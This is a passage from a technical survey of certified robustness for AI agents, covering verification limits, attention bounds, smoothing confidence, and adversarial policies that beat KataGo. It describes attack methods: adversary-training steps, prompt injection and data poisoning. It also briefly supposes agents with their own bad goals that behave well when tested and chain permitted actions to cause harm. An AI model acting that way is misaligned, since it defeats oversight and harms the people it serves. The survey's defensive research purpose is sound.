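The proof uses networks that imitate a very simple computer, with a numbered list of instructions and two counters. Each instruction adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, or jumps to another instruction if a counter is at zero. The network receives the current instruction number and the two counter values, and outputs the next three values. Applied repeatedly, it reaches the target state exactly when the computer reaches its "stop" instruction. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it stops, so none can decide for every such network whether it reaches the target state. This holds even with only six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single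 starting state.

This doesn't rule out proofs about particular controllers, such as the proof for the taxiing aircraft, which holds without a time limit. The construction also needs counters that can grow without limit. A controller that stores its state with finite precision has finitely many states, so a complete search would eventually finish, though usually not in a practical amount of time.

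If the environment also follows linear rules, even if it switches between several sets of them, a search can find any violation that exists, but the search may never end if the system is safe.

Analyzing a fixed number of steps together turns the loop into a single deep network. Froese and colleagues proved that, even with a fixed number of inputs, the worst-case time to certify a deep network grows like its width raised to a power proportional to its number of layers. Doubling the number of steps could therefore square the running time. But their theorem covers deep networks in general, and repeated copies of one controller may be easier to certify.

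It is unclear whether exact certification is always possible for networks with smooth activation functions, because their outputs involve exponentials. *Verisig* (2018) shows that an exact algorithm exists for a single pass through a network with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, its proof depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials.

### Verified networks and deployed language models

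In the 2026 competition results described earlier, the largest network had 138 million parameters, but the largest vision transformer, which uses attention as language models do, had only 76,000. A language model with 8 billion parameters is about 100,000 times larger than that transformer. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters.

Longer outputs are also harder to certify, because a language model writes one token at a time and reads each one back before writing the next. A proof about a 100-token tool call would therefore have to cover 100 passes through the model and every token choice that an attack could change.

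Attention layers are also harder to bound than the layers in most verified networks. An attention layer lets each position in a text or picture use information from the others. It scores the relevance of each pair of positions by multiplying numbers from one by numbers from the other. The softmax function then turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses the weights to average the information from all the positions.

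The multiplications are hard to bound tightly because an attack can change both factors. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1. When both are 0, their product is 0, but the standard linear bounds allow any value from −1 to 1. The largest error for a ReLU over the same range is ½, and splitting on the sign of its input removes this error. Halving both ranges of a product cuts its largest error to a quarter, but repeated splitting never removes the error because the product stays curved.

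Bounds on softmax lose precision in another way. Suppose a layer averages two positions that both hold the value 1, and an attack can move each weight between 0.27 and 0.73. The average is always 1 because the weights add up to 1, but a verifier that bounds each weight separately gets a range from 0.54 to 1.46.

Transformers usually also contain normalization layers, which divide by a standard deviation that depends on the input. Akinwande and colleagues avoided these layers in their world model because verifiers bound the division loosely. They also call efficient bounds for attention an open problem.

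An experiment on the braking task measured how much computation attention requires by allotting about 10 hours of GPU time to each of three distance-estimating networks. Certification of each network began with the same 100 cells of starting states and continued to others if time remained.

| Network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Minutes per proved cell | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
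| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 4.9 | 0.38 m |
| Small attention | 112,000 | 55 | 10.8 | 0.38 m |
| Full-size attention | 1,730,000 | 10 | 58 | 0.17 m |

At similar size and accuracy, attention roughly doubled the time each proof took. The full-size network was more than twice as accurate but multiplied the time per proof by another five. The real difference may be larger, because the verifier started with the cells that had the most room to stop, so the full-size network's ten cells were probably among the easiest. Some runs shared a processor, so the times are approximate.

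### Confidence over many decisions

A smoothing certificate usually has a failure probability of up to 0.001. That may be acceptable for one image, but a controller that acts 20 times a second makes 10,000 decisions in just over eight minutes. If each certificate fails with probability 0.001, about ten will be false. A false certificate does no harm by itself, but an attacker could exploit it. Delattre and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the smoothed version of their gate, whose stated confidence applies to single decisions, not a whole deployment.

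Requiring higher confidence reduces the certified radius only slightly. With a failure probability of one in a million per decision, the chance that any of 10,000 certificates is false is at most 1%. When all 100,000 noisy copies agree, this stricter requirement reduces the largest certifiable radius from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. When 99% agree and σ = 0.5, the radius shrinks from 1.145 to about 1.136. If all the copies agree, doubling the number of samples restores the original radius.

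A system without a fixed lifetime can divide its permitted risk unequally among its decisions. If decision t gets a share of 1/(t(t + 1)), the shares never add up to more than 1. With a total risk of 1%, the ten-thousandth decision is allowed a failure probability of about 10⁻¹⁰, and its largest radius is still 3.50σ.

The samples themselves take much more computation. Certifying 10,000 decisions with 100,000 copies each takes a billion runs of the network. Lei and colleagues use only 10,000 copies, but each certificate still takes 6 seconds, which is 120 times too slow for making 20 decisions a second on the same hardware.

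Policy smoothing avoids this computation because it certifies the agent's average return before deployment. A single confidence level then covers that average for all later episodes, as long as neither the agent nor its environment changes.

### Before or during deployment

Developers can spend weeks on a proof before deployment if it covers every situation the agent will meet, though retraining the network usually means redoing the proof. A certificate computed during deployment applies to the actual input, but the agent has to wait for it. The table lists the largest or most demanding cases from the work covered here.

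| Method | What it certifies | Largest case shown | Cost | When the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | One label within an L2 radius | Full-size ImageNet pictures | 10,000 to 100,000 network runs per picture | During |
| Formal verification with α,β-CROWN | A stated property over a set of inputs | 138 million parameters, with some single-pixel changes | About 2 seconds for many aircraft questions; exponential time in the worst case | Before for fixed input ranges, during for new inputs |
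| CROP's action certificates | One action within an L2 radius | Atari episodes of 500 steps | 10,000 network runs per action | During |
| Policy smoothing | Average return under attack | 999 steps of Mountain Car | 10,000 practice episodes, then one network run per step | Mostly before |
| Closed-loop verification by Akinwande and colleagues | No crash, given a model of the camera | Two state variables and 32 × 32 pictures | 1,043 GPU-hours for the whole greyscale problem | Before |
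| CertVLA, by Lu and colleagues | Actions close to a patch-free prediction | A robot model with 7 billion parameters | 66 to 4,161 model runs per certified decision with 64 masks | During, after calibration |
| Erase-and-check | Detection of harmful prompts with added tokens | 20 tokens added at the end | 21 filter checks per prompt | During |
| Voting by Ghitu and Wicker | Tool calls despite corrupted training data | 500 models with a billion parameters each | 150 seconds per query on one GPU | Training before, voting during |
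| CAGE, by Delattre and colleagues | One authorization decision | Records with up to 18 alternatives to check | Under 1 microsecond with exact rules, 7 to 132 milliseconds with a trained gate | During |
| Dongol's relative security | No additional leaks through injected instructions | 25 small example agents | A computer-checked development of 31,600 lines | Before, plus a gate check for each tool call |

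## Which attacks would a certificate rule out?

A certificate rules out an attack only if the attack stays within the perturbation set and the certified property excludes the harm. Both conditions can hold for threats with a measurable size, such as sensor noise. They are much harder to meet when an opponent wins by making legal moves. A proof also cannot correct a specification that describes the wrong behavior.

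| Threat | Certificate that could exclude it | Assumption | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Closed-loop proof, or policy smoothing for the average return | Errors stay within a limit or a total budget | A frozen sensor |
| Patch in view | CertVLA's masks, for decisions that pass the check | One patch per image, below a stated size | Two patches far apart |
| Altered actions | Closed-loop proof, or ReCePS for the average return | The attacker changes a limited number of actions | More changes than the limit |
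| Changed physics | Closed-loop proof over a range of conditions | The real conditions lie in that range | Unexpected ice |
| Stale or mislabelled tool data | CAGE's gate | One wrong label and limited drift | An invented record |
| Injected text | Information-flow control | Every tool call goes through the gate | False content in a permitted message |
| Poisoned training data | A vote among separately trained models | A limited number of corrupted examples | A corrupted pretrained model |
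| Hostile opponent | A bound on the worst result against any opponent | Someone can compute the bound | Almost everything in large games |
| Wrong specification | None | – | Any harm the specification permits |
| Agent with bad goals | A gate that assumes nothing about the model | The rules cover the harm, and the agent can't avoid the gate | Harm through permitted actions |

### Several threats at once

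The braking car shows how threats can add up. With sensor errors of up to 2 m and a stopping distance of 10 m, its guaranteed margin is only 2 m.

Now suppose an attacker can also cancel some of the car's braking decisions. Each cancellation uses up at most 1 m of the car's stopping margin, so the car can still stop in time after two. Weaker brakes also reduce this margin. If the attacker cancels no decisions, the proof holds for stopping distances of up to 12 m, so the brakes can be up to a sixth weaker than expected.

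Proving that a system is safe against each of these threats separately doesn't prove that it is safe against them together. The car could avoid a crash with four cancelled braking decisions if its sensor were perfect, or with sensor errors of up to 4 m if no decisions were cancelled. But if the errors can reach 4 m, a single cancelled decision can cause a crash. Delattre and colleagues proved that authorization gates have the same non-composition problem. The perturbation set therefore has to contain every combination of threats that could occur together.

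CertVLA's proof has a similar limit. It holds only if a single second mask hides everything the attacker changed, so it fails for two small patches in opposite corners of the picture, even if a mask could hide either patch alone.

Policy smoothing covers false observations but not changed physics. If the real floor is more slippery than the one the agent practiced on, its practice scores no longer measure how well it performs.

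### Bad data, hostile text and poisoned training

Most permission systems for language agents approve or block a tool call before the tool returns any data. Delattre and colleagues point out that this is too early for some decisions. Approving a transaction may be safe with one risk score and unsafe with another, so a gate without access to the score can't be right in both cases. In their tests, the right decision depended on the returned data in this way for about 44% of the matched pairs.

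Their own gate does read the data, but its guarantee depends on how wrong the data can be. They set the permitted drift at the 95th percentile of the errors they measured after deliberately introducing faults, so about one in twenty such errors would exceed it. They normally allow for one wrong label, and recommend allowing for two if an attacker can cause faults. The certificate excludes invented identities and compromised endpoints (attacker-controlled machines at either end of a connection).

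For injected text, guarantees that limit what the text can cause are more reliable than guarantees that assume a limit on the text. Erase-and-check's guarantee holds only if the attacker adds no more than a set number of tokens, but a stranger writing an email can add any number. An information-flow rule that lets only the user choose a payment's recipient prevents an email from choosing it, whatever the email's length or wording.

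The limits on poisoned training data are also hard to justify in practice. In Ghitu and Wicker's test, the vote could tolerate at most 249 corrupted examples out of 50,000. If strangers wrote 1% of the examples, an attacker could have written as many as 500.

### An opponent who only makes legal moves

An adversarial policy is a player trained to make one particular opponent perform badly. Unlike the attacks considered so far, which rely on something false or broken, it uses ordinary moves that the opponent sees correctly.

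In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against copies of themselves. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker collapsed and moved its limbs strangely, and the runner often fell over without being touched. When the runner could no longer see the blocker's position, it did much better against this adversary, though worse against normal blockers.

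Those robots played below human level, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo chooses moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and it plays better when it searches more.

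The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The training worked as follows:

1. The adversary started with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. It learned only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's would just have made it another normal Go player.
3. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
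4. Once it won often enough, it moved on to a later version of KataGo or one with more search.

The first adversary, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which let the adversary end the game while ahead on points.

Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule that let KataGo pass only when passing could no longer change the result. This rule, a shield, eliminated losses from passing too early, whatever the opponent did, and hardly changed KataGo's general strength. But it covered only passing, and when the team repeated the attack, a second adversary found another weakness.

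The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It was trained with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, it lost 72% of games. Human amateurs could beat the adversary. Human experts could also learn its strategy and use it to beat several superhuman programs.

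KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to the program's training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two of their own. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

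| Defence | New attack | Positions searched per move by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | Making KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
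| The same | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The newly trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096. After nine rounds, the defended program also beat every attacker it had trained against. But it had learned to recognise those particular rings, and it lost again to slight variations that a person would find no harder to handle.

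Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They suggest that a program trained on enough different attacks might become fully robust, or that a program could keep learning while attackers probe it. Either approach might work, but surviving every known attack would not give a program a certificate.

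A certificate for KataGo would have to put an upper bound on its exploitability, meaning how much worse than perfect play its result could be against the best possible opponent. An adversarial policy gives only a lower bound. Exploitability can be calculated exactly in some small games, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. With 100 legal moves at each turn, ten moves by the opponent allow about 10²⁰ sequences.

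### Proving that a bad action is stable

Suppose someone had certified every KataGo move against small changes to its board input. KataGo received the correct board throughout these games, so it could still have lost them with every certificate valid. The certificates would have proved only that small changes to the input would not have changed its moves, including the losing ones.

The unchanged-action certificate guarantees only that an attack won't change the agent's action, so it can certify an action that was already a mistake. A larger certified radius then guarantees that the mistake will persist under larger perturbations. Certified accuracy for classifiers avoids this problem by counting only pictures that the classifier labels correctly, but an agent at work has no list of correct actions to check against.

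A wrong specification causes the same problem for certificates about return. Syed and colleagues describe an agent that sends spam because its goal is to get as many email responses as possible. If the reward is the number of responses, a certificate that guarantees a high return under attack could also guarantee a lot of spam. They also describe an agent that deletes files still in use because their names contain "old". A proof that it deletes every file matching "old", and no others, would be correct but would not protect the files in use.

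An agent may also pursue bad goals of its own, without any attacker. Noninterference doesn't rule this out, since an agent that always pays its own account, regardless of what is on the invoices, satisfies it: untrusted data has no influence on the payment. Statistical tests can also fail if the agent behaves well whenever it detects one, because the sampled episodes then don't represent its later behaviour and the stated confidence doesn't apply.

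A gate is more useful because its proof covers every policy behind it, including a malicious one. But a malicious agent can look for harmful sequences of permitted actions. If a gate allows payments of up to $1,000 to approved suppliers, the agent could make 50 payments of $1,000 and waste $50,000. A daily spending limit would stop that, but the gate's designers would have to anticipate the problem and include one.

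### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group. North Korea rejects the accusation, according to *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (AsiaOne, 2026).

According to Binance's report on the attack, quoted in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), hackers gained control of a software engineer's computer after a fake job interview. On 20 October, they used an internal Binance AI tool through that computer to compromise the machines of two colleagues who worked on the exchange's wallets. Nine days later, they launched the theft from one of those machines with credentials stolen from the other.

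The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* quotes Ori Segal, who runs a security company. He considers the use of the victim's AI tool the only new part of the attack and says none of the other steps needed a model.

Neither Muncaster nor AsiaOne explains how the attackers used the tool, so we can't tell which certificate, if any, could have helped. If they planted instructions in material that the tool read while working for someone else, information-flow control could have stopped those instructions from triggering new actions. If they instead gave the tool requests from the engineer's computer, defences against prompt injection wouldn't have helped, because they trust the user's requests and the user would have been the attacker. CAGE's certificate wouldn't apply in that case either, since it excludes compromised endpoints. Certificates about small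 changes to an input wouldn't have helped in either case.

A gate around the tool could have covered both. It might block any request from one employee's account that would change another employee's computer, unless the second employee approves that exact change on a separate device. Engineers could prove that the gate's code enforces this rule for every action the model proposes. The proof would assume that the tool has no other way to reach those computers and that the attackers don't control the approving device.

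This is ordinary access control with a proof added, and it requires no theorem about neural networks. Access control might have blocked the step even without the proof. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, though Muncaster gives no details of the new design.

It is also unclear whether blocking this step would have prevented the theft, since the attackers had already spent months looking for ways in and might have found another. The response to the theft shows why a gate has to cover every route. Binance suspended withdrawals, but AsiaOne reports that this alone couldn't stop all the unauthorised transfers. The last one came almost four hours after the first.

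### How wide should a threat model be?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that small-norm threat models match few real attackers. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. Someone who uploads a banned video can crop it or add a border. These attackers rarely need the altered input to look identical to the original.

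They also point out that an attacker with a free choice of inputs can use the model's ordinary mistakes. Against such an attacker, certified training can make a system less secure. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets fewer than 10% of unaltered pictures wrong. The network certified for changes of 8/255 gets 43% wrong, so an attacker choosing pictures at random would need two or three tries on average to find a mistake.

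The best defense of norm-ball research is that robustness to small changes is a minimum requirement. An attacker who may make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a model that fails against small changes can't be secure against that attacker. The model's ordinary mistakes are also of little use to an attacker who needs one particular picture misread. And bound propagation, which was developed for norm balls, now helps verify controllers whose sensors have small errors. These points justify the research, but they don't make a norm-ball certificate evidence of security against someone who can knock down the sign.

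Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a much wider kind of guarantee in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof connecting them. One version of the guarantee would be

P(π violates φ in W) ≤ δ for every W in a set of world models,

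where π is the policy, φ the specification and δ the accepted risk. In the emergency-braking benchmark, W consists of the equations of motion and the camera surrogate, and φ requires the distance to the obstacle to stay above zero. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this approach to far more general systems.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) doubts that formal verification can work for the most serious threats. A proof applies to a model of the world, and Dickson expects such models to be rough approximations at best, accurate only for short periods. Biology and human society are much harder to model than a braking car, and even for the car, the only complete proof relied on a poor surrogate model of the camera.

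Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to predict everything. It can be deliberately cautious and allow for more than could really happen. The braking proof assumes only a maximum size for the sensor's errors. Information-flow control goes further and assumes that strangers could write any text at all.

But caution makes an agent less useful. If the model allows people to react to a message in any way, some reaction will lead to disaster, so the verifier can't approve any message. Ruling out the unlikely reactions would require a reliable theory of how people behave, which nobody has. The approach therefore looks most promising where a simple limit is enough to prevent harm, such as a stopping distance or a list of permitted recipients. Dickson's objection is hardest to answer when the harm depends on human decisions.

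Writing the world model is only part of the difficulty. In Go, the rules are a perfect world model and "don't lose" is a clear specification, yet nobody has produced such a certificate for KataGo. Supporters of guaranteed safety could answer that developers should build systems to be provable from the start instead of verifying a finished network. The passing rule is a small example, since it gave KataGo a guarantee against every opponent with almost no loss of strength. However, the guarantee covered only one way of losing, and the next adversary beat KataGo using a different method.
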